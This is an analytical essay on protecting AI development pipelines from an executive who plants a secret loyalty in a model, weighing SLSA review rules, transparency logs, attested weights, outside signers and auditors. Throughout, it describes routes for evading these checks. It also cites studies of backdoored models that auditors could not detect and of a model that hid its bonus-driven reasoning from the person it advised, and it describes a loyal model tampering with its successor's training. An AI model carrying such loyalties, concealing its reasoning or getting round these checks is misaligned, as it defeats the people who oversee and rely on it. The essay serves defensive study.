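The third column contains no "prevents" because SLSA enforces the company's decisions, and here the attack is one of those decisions. Even so, an executive can't quietly lower a SLSA level. If they abolish two-party review, new revisions no longer qualify for Source L4, and the source control system must not claim that level in the summaries it issues for them. The company also has to document what each of its controls means. SLSA's questions for assessing a source control system include how it stops an organisation's controls from getting weaker, with examples such as controls that nobody can change, alerts to a project's maintainers, and a public declaration of every change to the controls. The public declaration would probably trouble an executive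 most, because they can tell staff to ignore an alert.

SLSA lets the organisation choose its trusted people and has no test of their independence. A careful executive would therefore leave the rules in place and appoint two friends, who would qualify.

SLSA's optional "expert code review" control would make this somewhat harder. Each part of the source has named experts, and a change needs approval from an expert for every part it touches. A developer could name its safety and security staff as the experts for the behaviour specification and the reward definitions. The executive would then have to persuade particular people instead of any two reviewers. The executive could still replace those people, but replacing the head of security attracts far more attention than choosing a friendly reviewer.

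### How many people must keep the secret

SLSA mainly increases the number of people an executive needs to carry out an attack. A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how much that could help.

Suppose the executive needs n helpers, and each one independently refuses or reports the scheme with probability q = 0.3. The scheme stays hidden only if nobody does either, which has probability (1 − q)ⁿ = 0.7ⁿ. That is 70% with one helper, 49% with two and about 24% with four.

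Under two-party review, an executive needs one helper if they are a trusted person who can write the change themselves, and two if they are not. On these numbers, taking executives off the list of trusted people reduces an attacking executive's chance of success from 70% to 49%, with almost no disadvantage to the company. If two further people have to approve a change to the release check's expectations, the chance drops to 24%.

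The weak point in this calculation is the assumption that each person decides independently. People who built a company together may share a deep loyalty to its leader, or a conviction that the leader ought to control the technology. Others share a fear of losing their jobs, because their stock has not vested or their visas depend on their employment. Once one colleague has agreed, the next will find it harder to refuse.

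Suppose half of all teams are so loyal or so frightened that nobody refuses or reports, while in the other half each person does so with probability 0.6. The average is still 0.3, but the chance of concealment with n helpers is now 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4ⁿ. With four helpers it is 51% instead of 24%, and adding more helpers cannot bring it below 50%.

The calculation also treats a refusal as a report, but an executive who is quietly refused can ask somebody else. Suppose that of every ten people approached, seven agree, two decline quietly and one reports the scheme. If the executive keeps asking until someone agrees or reports, the chance of filling each place without being reported is 0.7 ÷ (0.7 + 0.1), or 87.5%.

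| Assumption | One helper | Two helpers | Four helpers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpers decide independently, and any refusal ends the scheme | 70% | 49% | 24% |
| Half of all teams never refuse | 70% | 58% | 51% |
| Helpers decide independently, and the executive replaces quiet refusers | 88% | 77% | 59% |

If everyone who refused an improper order also reported it, the values in the last row would fall to those in the first. A company might therefore gain more from a safe way to report such orders than from a third approver on the same team. It should also choose approvers who have different managers and different reasons to be loyal.

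Deception reduces n further, because n includes only the people who would understand what they were doing. A helper who believes an innocent explanation sees no reason to refuse, and a plausible business reason is more convincing from the chief executive than from a junior colleague.

Past corporate deceptions suggest that groups can keep quiet for years. Besides Volkswagen, Banerjee and Aarne cite Enron, an energy company that hid its debts, and Theranos, which sold blood tests that did not work as it claimed. Each deception required the silence of more than one person. Former Theranos employees did eventually talk to a journalist and to regulators, so extra accomplices do create a risk for the executive. But exposure may take years, and a widely used model could do a great deal of harm in that time.

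### AI agents as accomplices

An executive may need fewer human helpers as AI agents do more of the work. The assumption of independence also fits agents poorly, because copies of one model will probably react alike to an improper order that people might react to in different ways.

There is some evidence that a model's place in an organisation can affect its advice. In *Loyalty Capture*, So and Imas (2026) had eight models from eight developers advise a fictional company. Its chief executive would receive a $250,000 bonus if operating income reached $9.8 million. The forecast was $40,000 above this target in some trials and $30,000 below it in others. The models had to recommend how much to spend on research or marketing, and cutting either would raise income now but do the company some harm later.

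Every model received instructions to be objective. The system prompts differed only in the two sentences specifying whether the model reported to the chief executive, the board or an outside auditor. The request also named the matching recipient.

Models that reported to the chief executive recommended cutting an extra 8.1% of the budget on average when the bonus was at risk, compared with when it was safe. The increase was 3.5 percentage points for models reporting to the board and 4.3 for those reporting to the auditor, so reporting to the chief executive accounted for roughly four of the 8.1 points. When the spending had no effect on the bonus, So and Imas found no such shift. In a follow-up with four of the models, the increase was 12.2 points when the bonus belonged to the model's own boss and 4.2 when it belonged to another executive.

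The effect is modest, and the comparison with the auditor alone was only marginally significant. Three of the eight models (o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Haiku) showed no significant increase. All eight are old by the standards of late 2026, and giving slanted spending advice is very different from helping to plant a secret loyalty. But nobody had asked the models to favour anyone. A company that relies on AI agents to resist improper orders should at least test whether they resist them, and should review what it tells the agents about whom they work for.

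The final advice may not reveal the problem. In one example, a model reasoned that cancelling a research programme would secure the bonus, then noted that the bonus should not be the main reason for the decision. It recommended the cancellation to the chief executive without mentioning either point. So and Imas caution that this example does not establish why the reasoning and the recommendation differ.

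SLSA's rule that only a human's approval counts is a useful safeguard against a malicious executive, though perhaps unintentionally. A developer that drops its human reviewers because they slow down its AI agents also removes some of the last people an executive would have to persuade.

### How researchers rank company leaders

Several researchers consider the leaders of AI companies one of the main threats. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that advanced AI could let a small group, or even one person, seize power. Coups have always needed the cooperation of many people, any of whom could refuse, but AI systems could replace them. One danger they describe is that the leaders of an AI project could build systems secretly loyal to themselves, such as military robots that pass every security test and later take part in a coup.

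Some people who study secret loyalties rank company leaders and states above all other attackers. Senior executives and technical leads have access to the training systems and may be able to bypass monitoring. They will also probably be among the last people AI replaces at the company, so they would still be there when few others were left to object.

Banerjee and Aarne, whose report the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy published, take a wider view. They compare four kinds of attacker.

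| Attacker | Main motives | What holds them back | How likely an attack is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nation-states | Military advantage, intelligence, sabotage | Diplomatic costs and retaliation | Most likely |
| Insiders | Foreign recruitment, ideology, personal grievance | Criminal prosecution and civil claims | Moderately likely |
| Misaligned AI agents | Goals that arose during training | Limited abilities so far | Plausible in the near future |
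| Terrorist organisations | Political aims, survival | Small budgets, limited skills, retaliation | Moderately likely to try, less likely than a state to succeed |

They leave out ordinary criminals, who can make money more easily from ransomware or stolen data.

Executives belong to the second group, and Banerjee and Aarne think they deserve particular scrutiny. Senior leaders can often override security controls, explain unusual access as a business need and influence internal reviews. They think the temptation would be greatest if AI capabilities suddenly jumped and one company briefly had sole access to something transformative. They also warn against overlooking junior researchers, who work directly with the data and weights and attract less attention than executives. The groups can overlap, since a foreign intelligence service might recruit an executive as readily as an engineer.

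*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) proposes what companies should disclose about the models they use internally, including the risk that staff or contractors with privileged access maliciously modify them. It notes that even leading developers have acknowledged that they cannot yet defend against sophisticated insiders, such as those working with a state's intelligence service. Under the proposal, companies would give regulators most of the evidence about insider defences in confidence, because a malicious employee could exploit the details. That precaution makes sense against an employee, but an executive can probably read the company's security plans already, and may be the person who approves what the regulator receives.

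### Doubts about the threat

One reason for doubt is that a sophisticated secret loyalty may be hard to create. When Banerjee and Aarne wrote, they thought models still lacked the intelligence, agency and situational awareness to scheme on somebody's behalf, though they expected this to change soon. Models have improved considerably since, so that judgement may be out of date.

*How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* explains why a secret loyalty is harder to train into a model than an ordinary backdoor. The attacker chooses both the trigger and the response for a backdoor, so the model only has to learn the link between them. For a broad loyalty, the attacker supplies a goal, and the model has to learn who the beneficiary is and what they want, recognize opportunities to help, and judge whether it could act without being caught. Teaching all this probably takes more than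 the 250 documents that were enough for a simple backdoor, which would give reviewers and data filters more chances to detect the attack.

Individual documents might also look more suspicious, but according to the post this is the weaker argument, because traits can pass through data that appears unrelated to them. In the Phantom Transfer experiments, for instance, models learned to favour the United Kingdom from data that no longer mentioned it. Naming the UK as a favourite country is very different, according to the post, from secretly planning to advance its interests. Nobody knows whether the same method could produce that kind of planning.

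These doubts apply mostly to broad loyalties. Lamerton and Roger (2026) have already trained versions of Qwen 2.5, an open model, to favour a particular party under specific conditions. In realistic conditions, auditors who could only question the models failed to tell them apart from normal ones. An executive might be satisfied with a loyalty that narrow, such as one that makes the model give a competitor slightly worse advice.

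An executive would also be a fairly obvious suspect. Testers can list the people and organisations that a model might plausibly have been made loyal to, whereas a backdoor's trigger could be almost any string of text. The post suggests "is this model loyal to its developer?" as a useful question for testers to ask. Each test takes a lot of work, because testers have to compare the model's behaviour across many situations and rule out chance. At most companies they would also be investigating their own boss, who could cut their budget or set their priorities, a problem the post doesn't discuss.

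Most of the time, most executives probably have little motive to manipulate the model secretly. The head of a leading AI company is already rich and influential, can shape the model openly, and would risk prison and ruin by doing so in secret. But an executive with an illegal aim can't pursue it through open policy, and the potential gain grows as governments and companies hand more decisions to the model. The evidence for the threat consists largely of scenarios and precedents from other industries, which is too little to support a confident estimate of its likelihood. A sceptic could still accept the easiest precautions, such as removing executives' technical privileges and giving approvers different managers, because they also protect against stolen accounts and careless mistakes.

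### What SLSA still makes harder

Without SLSA's controls, an executive might need only one engineer with access to the storage system, who could swap a checkpoint without anyone else knowing. With SLSA, the executive would have to involve more people or change a policy where others could see it. Both make the attack harder, even if shared loyalty among employees makes them weaker obstacles than the number of people involved would suggest.

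Records may matter even more, because they can outlast an executive's control of the company. The history that Source L2 protects names the author of each change. SLSA also aims to keep code and its history available for investigations, though it gives this less weight than integrity. An executive might control everyone who could investigate today, but executives leave, companies are sold and boards withdraw their support. A reviewer who fears the current chief executive may also worry about what the next one will find. This partly restores the deterrent that Build L2 depends on.

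The same records would make it harder for a company to convincingly blame an unknown rogue employee after a scandal if they showed that two senior managers had approved the data list in question. But the records name the people who approved a change, so an executive who gave the order in conversation would not appear in them. The people who helped could end up taking all the blame.

Another optional SLSA control could help with this by preserving the description of each change and all the discussion around it, which nobody should be able to edit once the change is accepted. A company could add a rule that every change to the behaviour specification, the reward definitions or the training data must name the person who asked for it. Helpers would then have a selfish reason to tell the truth, and an executive who asked them to leave the name out would make them suspicious. SLSA allows pseudonymous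 accounts, which suits volunteers on open-source projects, so the company would also have to link each account to a real person.

*How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* argues that today's model is unlikely to be the one in use when the stakes are highest, so an attacker would probably have to pass a secret loyalty on to later models. Each transfer has to go through training data, weights, prompts or rewards, where SLSA's rules would apply. If an executive needed two new helpers for each of two generations, the first row of the table above would give a 24% chance that the scheme stays hidden through both.

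The post also describes scenarios, which it attributes to Davidson (2026), where the loyal model does this work itself. While helping to train its successor, the model tampers with the process to pass on its loyalty, so the executive needs no further human helpers. Requiring two people to approve each change to the training process would keep humans involved, provided they understood the changes the model proposed.

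The people who administer the systems holding all these records work for the executive. Someone who can order a harmful change can also order staff to delete the evidence, so the history is much safer if someone outside the company holds a copy.

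## Checks held outside the company

An executive has no authority over a regulator, a nonprofit or a customer's own software. Several arrangements therefore give outsiders control of a check that an attacker would need to get past.

| Arrangement | What outsiders hold | What it makes harder | Main cost | How executives could get round it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency log | Countersigned summaries of a public list of releases | Serving a secret second version; rewriting the record later | Low, but somebody must read the entries | Log the harmful model as a routine update, or stop logging |
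| Custody of expectations | The list of approved code, data and models | Quietly changing what the release check accepts | A delay to each change | Mislead the custodian about the reason for a change |
| Release signature | A key that every release needs | Releasing a model that no outsider has examined | A delay to each release | Run the model on machines that don't check |
| Independent rebuilders | The inputs, and machines to repeat the training | Signing false provenance | Very high, and it exposes secrets | Put the harmful data in the declared inputs |
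| Platform assessment | Findings from an inspection | Leaving administrators unsupervised | Fees and staff time | Choose the assessor and narrow the scope |

### How a transparency log works

A transparency log is a list that its operator can add to but can't otherwise change without others noticing. Logs have helped to expose falsely issued website certificates for more than a decade. An AI developer could use one for its releases, such as the converted legal model e90b:

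1. The company submits an entry with the model's name, version and hash, and the operator adds it to the end of the list.
2. The operator hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until one root hash remains. It signs the root along with the number of entries. Changing any entry, however old, would change the root.
3. To prove that e90b is on the list, the operator sends the user the hashes needed to get from that entry to the root. The user recomputes the root and compares. This takes three hashes for a log of eight entries and about 20 for a million.
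4. To prove that it has only added entries, the operator sends a similar set of hashes connecting an older root to the latest one. It could not produce them if it had altered or removed an old entry.

An operator could pass all these checks by keeping two separate lists. *Contour* (2017), a design for logging software releases, calls this a split view, in which a user sees a program in the log and assumes that others can inspect it, but the entry exists only in that user's copy. An executive could show one ministry a list containing the tampered model 5d88 and show everyone else a list without it.

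Independent witnesses make it much harder to get users to accept conflicting lists. Each witness stores the last root it signed and countersigns a new one only after checking that the new list extends the old. Users reject any root without enough countersignatures. If there are M witnesses and users require N signatures, two conflicting roots can both pass only if at least 2N − M witnesses sign both. With 15 witnesses and a requirement of eight, one dishonest witness could be enough. Requiring 12 signatures raises that to nine, but then four offline witnesses are enough to block every new release.

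Witnesses also make a signing key much less useful to someone who wants to use it in secret. *Keeping Authorities "Honest or Bust" with Decentralized Witness Cosigning* (2015) points out that a thief with the key would have to show each statement to many witnesses before users accepted it. The same applies to an executive who orders the key's rightful holder to sign.

The existing witness network is small. transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* describes 15 devices that custodians run in different places, but one team, TrustFabric, backs all of them. TrustFabric is a Google team, and in April 2026 transparency.dev listed only development and staging versions of its other witnesses. Google's competitors and anyone worried about Google's executives would presumably want witnesses with more varied backers.

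Witnesses don't read the entries, so someone else must. transparency.dev's *Transparency Logs* warns that people can log false information, and that a log nobody reads promptly is useful only for investigating afterwards. A reader also has to download the whole log, because a search service could leave out the incriminating entry.

Who can recognise a bad entry depends on what the log contains. Anyone can rebuild open-source firmware and compare the hash, but only a website's owner can be sure that a certificate for the site is false. A closed model is more like the certificate, because outsiders see a hash but only the company knows which file it belongs to. Sigstore recommends a public log of model signatures so that a rogue insider can't release models in the company's name unnoticed. But if the insider runs the company, the employees who monitor the log work for that insider.

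Outsiders could do more if the company had to explain every entry in public. If it had announced three models and the log contained four, a journalist or regulator could ask about the fourth. An executive would then do better to release the disloyal model to everyone as an ordinary update. The log would not prevent that, but it would stop the company from later passing off a different file as the one it had released.

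### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Users' devices enforce a log in Private Cloud Compute (PCC), the server system behind Apple's more demanding AI features. Apple designed PCC mainly to keep users' data private, even from its own administrators.

According to Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, the company records a hash of all the code on its servers in an append-only public log. Before an iPhone sends a request, it checks signed evidence of what the server is running. It encrypts the request so that only servers whose hashes match a logged release can read it. An administrator who installed an altered version would therefore receive no readable requests. The servers also have no remote shell, the usual way for an administrator to log in and make changes.

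Apple publishes the software itself for outsiders to inspect, but may take up to 90 days after logging a release to do so. A harmful version could run for that long before anyone outside Apple examined it, although Apple couldn't remove its log entry undetected.

Another feature makes it hard to single out a victim. Requests pass through another company's relay, which hides the user's internet address, and the system that assigns servers has no information about who sent them. An executive would therefore struggle to send one ministry's questions to a special server. Most AI developers couldn't copy this easily, because their business customers log in to named accounts.

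Apple's leadership still has ways to defeat the system. Each server proves its identity with a certificate that Apple issues. In a forum comment quoted in *Security Research on Private Cloud Compute* (2024), a user called mike_hearn argues that Apple could certify a key generated outside its chips, and that nobody could detect this remotely. Apple both makes the chips and runs the servers. With ordinary trusted hardware, a different company makes the chip, so the operator can't forge the evidence.

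In June 2026, Apple began extending PCC to Google's data centres, which use chips from Nvidia, Intel and Google. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* explains that the evidence for any component that could leak user data now depends on at least two independent suppliers. Apple also keeps an append-only ledger of the hardware. This partly answers the objection for the new servers, since Apple can't forge another manufacturer's signature. But Apple's devices accept only PCC software that Apple has approved, and Apple writes the operating system that does the checking. Its executives could order an update that weakened the check, although they would have to send it to phones that outside researchers can examine.

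None of this shows how Apple trained its models. A model with a secret loyalty could run on PCC and pass every check.

### Proving which weights are running

The same approach works for model weights. Tinfoil, a company that hosts AI models on trusted hardware, includes a hash of the approved weights in the evidence a server produces when it starts. The server's operating system then checks each block of the weights as it loads and rejects any block that doesn't match. According to Tinfoil (2026), loading takes about 80% longer in the worst case, but the model answers at full speed afterwards.

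If the weights are public, anyone can download them, compute the hash and compare it with the server's. If they are private, customers can tell only whether the model has changed since they last checked. They would still detect a swap like the one from 7c2e to 5d88, but not a loyalty that was in the model from the start.

*Attestable Audit* (2026) describes a way to give customers verifiable test results for secret weights. An auditing program runs inside trusted hardware, tests the weights and signs the results together with the weights' hash. An open-source server later reports the hash of the weights it has loaded, so customers can tell that the results apply to the model they are using. The paper's example is a score for resisting malicious instructions hidden in text, which would be much more informative than a clean result on a loyalty test.

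A third method uses cryptographic proof instead of trusted hardware. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (November 2026) introduced FlashProve, which lets a provider commit to a model and then prove that each response came from it. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, puts the overhead of the proofs at 70 to 95 times.

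A company could instead prove a random sample of responses. Proving one in a thousand would add roughly 7% to 9.5% to the cost of answering and have about a 63% chance of catching a substitution that affected 1,000 responses. The customer or an outsider would have to choose the sample after the company had answered. Otherwise the company could use the approved model only when it expected a check.

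Anthropic reports that it has also built a prototype that runs on its production systems and checks that outputs come from a specific set of weights. But it acknowledges in its November announcement that people who query a model today can't check which one answered. No leading developer of closed models appears to offer customers such a check yet.

Model size is one obstacle to outside checks. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary of a May meeting on verifying AI development, reports that trusted hardware is typically unsuitable for serving the largest models, whose weights take up several terabytes. It adds that developers would themselves benefit from solving this problem, because the evidence used for outside checks would also protect them from insiders who tamper with deployed models.

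Secrecy is a poor reason to refuse this kind of check. A hash reveals nothing useful about the weights, and a competitor would mainly learn from a log how often the company updates its models.

### Custody of the expectations

An outsider could also hold the list that the release check uses. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) proposes something similar for a public agency that uses AI to assess funding applications. The agency signs a list with the hashes of the approved model, scoring rules, prompt template and software, and publishes it in a transparency log before the assessments begin. An outside verifier then compares the running system with the list. According to the paper, this prevents the agency from changing its policy retroactively.

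At an AI developer, a custodian with this role could stop an executive from adding a second data list the evening before a training run and removing it the next day. Storing and dating the list would cost little. If the custodian also had to approve each change, the executive would need to deceive or recruit someone whose pay and career they don't control.

The custodian's approval means little if it sees only hashes, because a hash doesn't show whether the data on a list is acceptable. It would need the right to inspect the data, or at least to question the people who prepared it. The company must also run a release check that reads the custodian's copy of the list. If executives can point the check at a different list, the custodian's copy will have no effect on the release.

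### A second signature on each release

A stronger arrangement would require an outside party to sign every model before anyone could serve it. *Software Distribution Transparency and Auditability* (2017) describes CHAINIAC, a system that does this for ordinary programs. Developers send each release to a group of independent servers for countersigning, and some of those servers also verify that the program matches its source code. For a model, the signer could check that every stage has provenance, that the test results belong to the right checkpoint, and that the people who approved the data list are who they seem to be.

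The signature matters only where software blocks models that lack it. Executives who control the serving machines could remove this check, so it would be stronger if a cloud provider or the customers' own software enforced it. Neither would stop an executive from using an unsigned model inside the company, where it could help train the next one.

The obvious objection to outside checks is that they cause delay. If a released model turns out to help people break into hospitals, the company may need to replace it within hours. The company could be allowed to return to a recently signed model without asking again, while a new model would still need a signature. System prompts are harder to handle because companies may want to change them at any time. A rule that covered only weights would be quicker to follow, but it would not have stopped the change to Grok's prompt.

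A signer who can block a release has power over the company, and may misuse it or give in to pressure from others. Requiring any two of three outside signers to approve a release would reduce the risk of one signer alone approving a bad model or holding up a good one.

### Independent rebuilders

SLSA's verified reproducible builds would go further by having independent organisations train the same model from the declared inputs. If they got identical weights, an executive could no longer get away with ordering an administrator to sign false provenance. The company would need training that gives exactly the same result each time, which is difficult but possible.

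According to SLSA, rebuilding does not address threats in the source or dependencies, so honest rebuilders would reproduce a loyalty planted in the model through the approved training data. SLSA's objections to rebuilding on grounds of secrecy and cost are also stronger for a leading AI developer than for an ordinary software company, since somebody would have to pay for a second training run. In-house rebuilders would offer little protection against a chief executive, who would be in charge of all of them.

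An outsider could instead repeat small parts of the work. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) presents AFTUNE, a system for customers who pay a company to fine-tune a proprietary model. The company records the values that pass between blocks of the model's layers and gives the customer hashes of them. The customer then chooses some layers and training steps, and trusted hardware repeats only those. According to the paper, this establishes two separate things: that nobody altered the records afterwards, and that the company did the recorded computation honestly.

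A public institute could check a developer's post-training in this way instead of the customer. This would be far cheaper than a full rebuild and would expose fewer secrets, but the institute could miss tampering in a step it didn't repeat.

### Who assesses the assessor

SLSA suggests that customers who buy closed-source software could use their contracts to require certification by a trusted auditor. At an AI developer, the auditor could establish the facts about administrators that provenance can't show.

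EY's *2026 Apple PCC SOC 3 Report* (June 2026) examines how Apple approves new PCC servers and concludes that Apple's controls were effective over the previous year. It gives no opinion on the integrity of Apple's AI services, and EY, an accounting firm, did not evaluate physical security at three outside data-centre companies. Apple's management defined the system's boundaries and wrote the assertion that EY examined. All of this is normal for an audit of this kind, but a customer who heard only that EY had audited PCC could easily think the audit covered more than it did.

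An auditor may also come to depend on the client. The forum commenter doubts that Apple's auditor would be willing and able to shut down the service over a bad result. An AI developer's executives could choose a lenient firm, restrict what it sees, or replace it after a critical report. It would help if customers or a regulator chose the auditor, and if the auditor could publish its findings and resign publicly without the company's permission. According to the workshop summary, the groups now evaluating AI models often have few resources and can see little of how developers make the models.

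Government teams are another option. Banerjee and Aarne recommend that US intelligence agencies test AI developers' infrastructure by trying to break into it. Those agencies have more relevant skills than an accounting firm and don't depend on the developer for fees.

### What the law requires

Neither of the two best-known sets of rules for leading AI developers requires a public log, an outside release signature or a rebuilt model.

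The European Commission published the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. The code is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories of its safety and security chapter commit to protecting their most capable models against insiders as well as outside attackers. The measures include background checks on staff who could get access to unreleased weights. These checks may keep out a foreign agent but are unlikely to expose a founder who already runs the company.

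California's SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, is more useful against an executive. It requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and Anthropic says its framework covers protecting model weights and the risk of sabotage by AI. As enacted, the law also protects certain employees from retaliation if they report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or suitable people within the company. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel for these reports. They must regularly share the reports with their officers and directors, but must not share a report with any officer or director accused in it.

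This protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the most serious safety risks, so an engineer who receives an odd request about a data list may not qualify. The law also counts an incident as a catastrophe only if it causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over a billion dollars in damage. The harm from a model that slants business advice in an executive's favour would probably fall below that threshold, and the engineer would have to rely on more general whistleblower laws.

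Anthropic has proposed making it illegal for a developer to lie about whether it follows its own framework. Existing whistleblower protections would then cover an employee who reported the lie, even without evidence of a looming catastrophe. A separate proposal (Anthropic, 2026) would count the "unauthorized, deliberate, malicious modification" of a model's weights as a critical safety incident. An executive could avoid this definition by claiming to have authorised the change. Replacing "unauthorized" with "secret or unauthorized", as in Banerjee and Aarne's definition of integrity, would remove that defence when the change was secret.

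State protections may not last. In June 2026, TNW's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* reported that Congress was negotiating a deal to override state AI laws in exchange for online safety legislation. Voluntary commitments are even easier to withdraw. Anthropic publishes a redacted version of its safety roadmap and says the goals in it may change.

### When the government is the attacker

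Moving a check outside the company doesn't help against a government that wants a model to be secretly loyal to it and can compel both the company and its outside checkers to cooperate. InfoQ's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute to Google Cloud for the First Time* (2026) quotes systems architect Jonathan Sandhu asking what happens to Apple's privacy guarantees if Google has to comply with a government request that wouldn't apply to Apple. Using several chip suppliers helps Apple less here than against a dishonest supplier, since Intel, Nvidia and Google are all American companies.

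A government with a formal veto over releases could also abuse it openly, for example by delaying a company's models until the company agreed to an unrelated demand. Relations between governments and AI companies can be hostile. In June 2026, Anthropic was in court over the Pentagon's decision to blacklist it as a supply chain risk.

According to the workshop summary, evidence from trusted hardware is not enough on its own against an attacker who has a state's resources and controls the data centre. The summary suggests adding outside measurements, such as sensors that record the chips' power use. These could help show that an undeclared training run had taken place, but would reveal little about what the model had learned.

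Spreading the checks across several countries would make it harder for one government to control them all. Companies would hesitate to give a foreign rebuilder their training data, and their governments might forbid it. But a witness needs only the log's hashes, so a developer could choose one in a country it would never trust with its weights.
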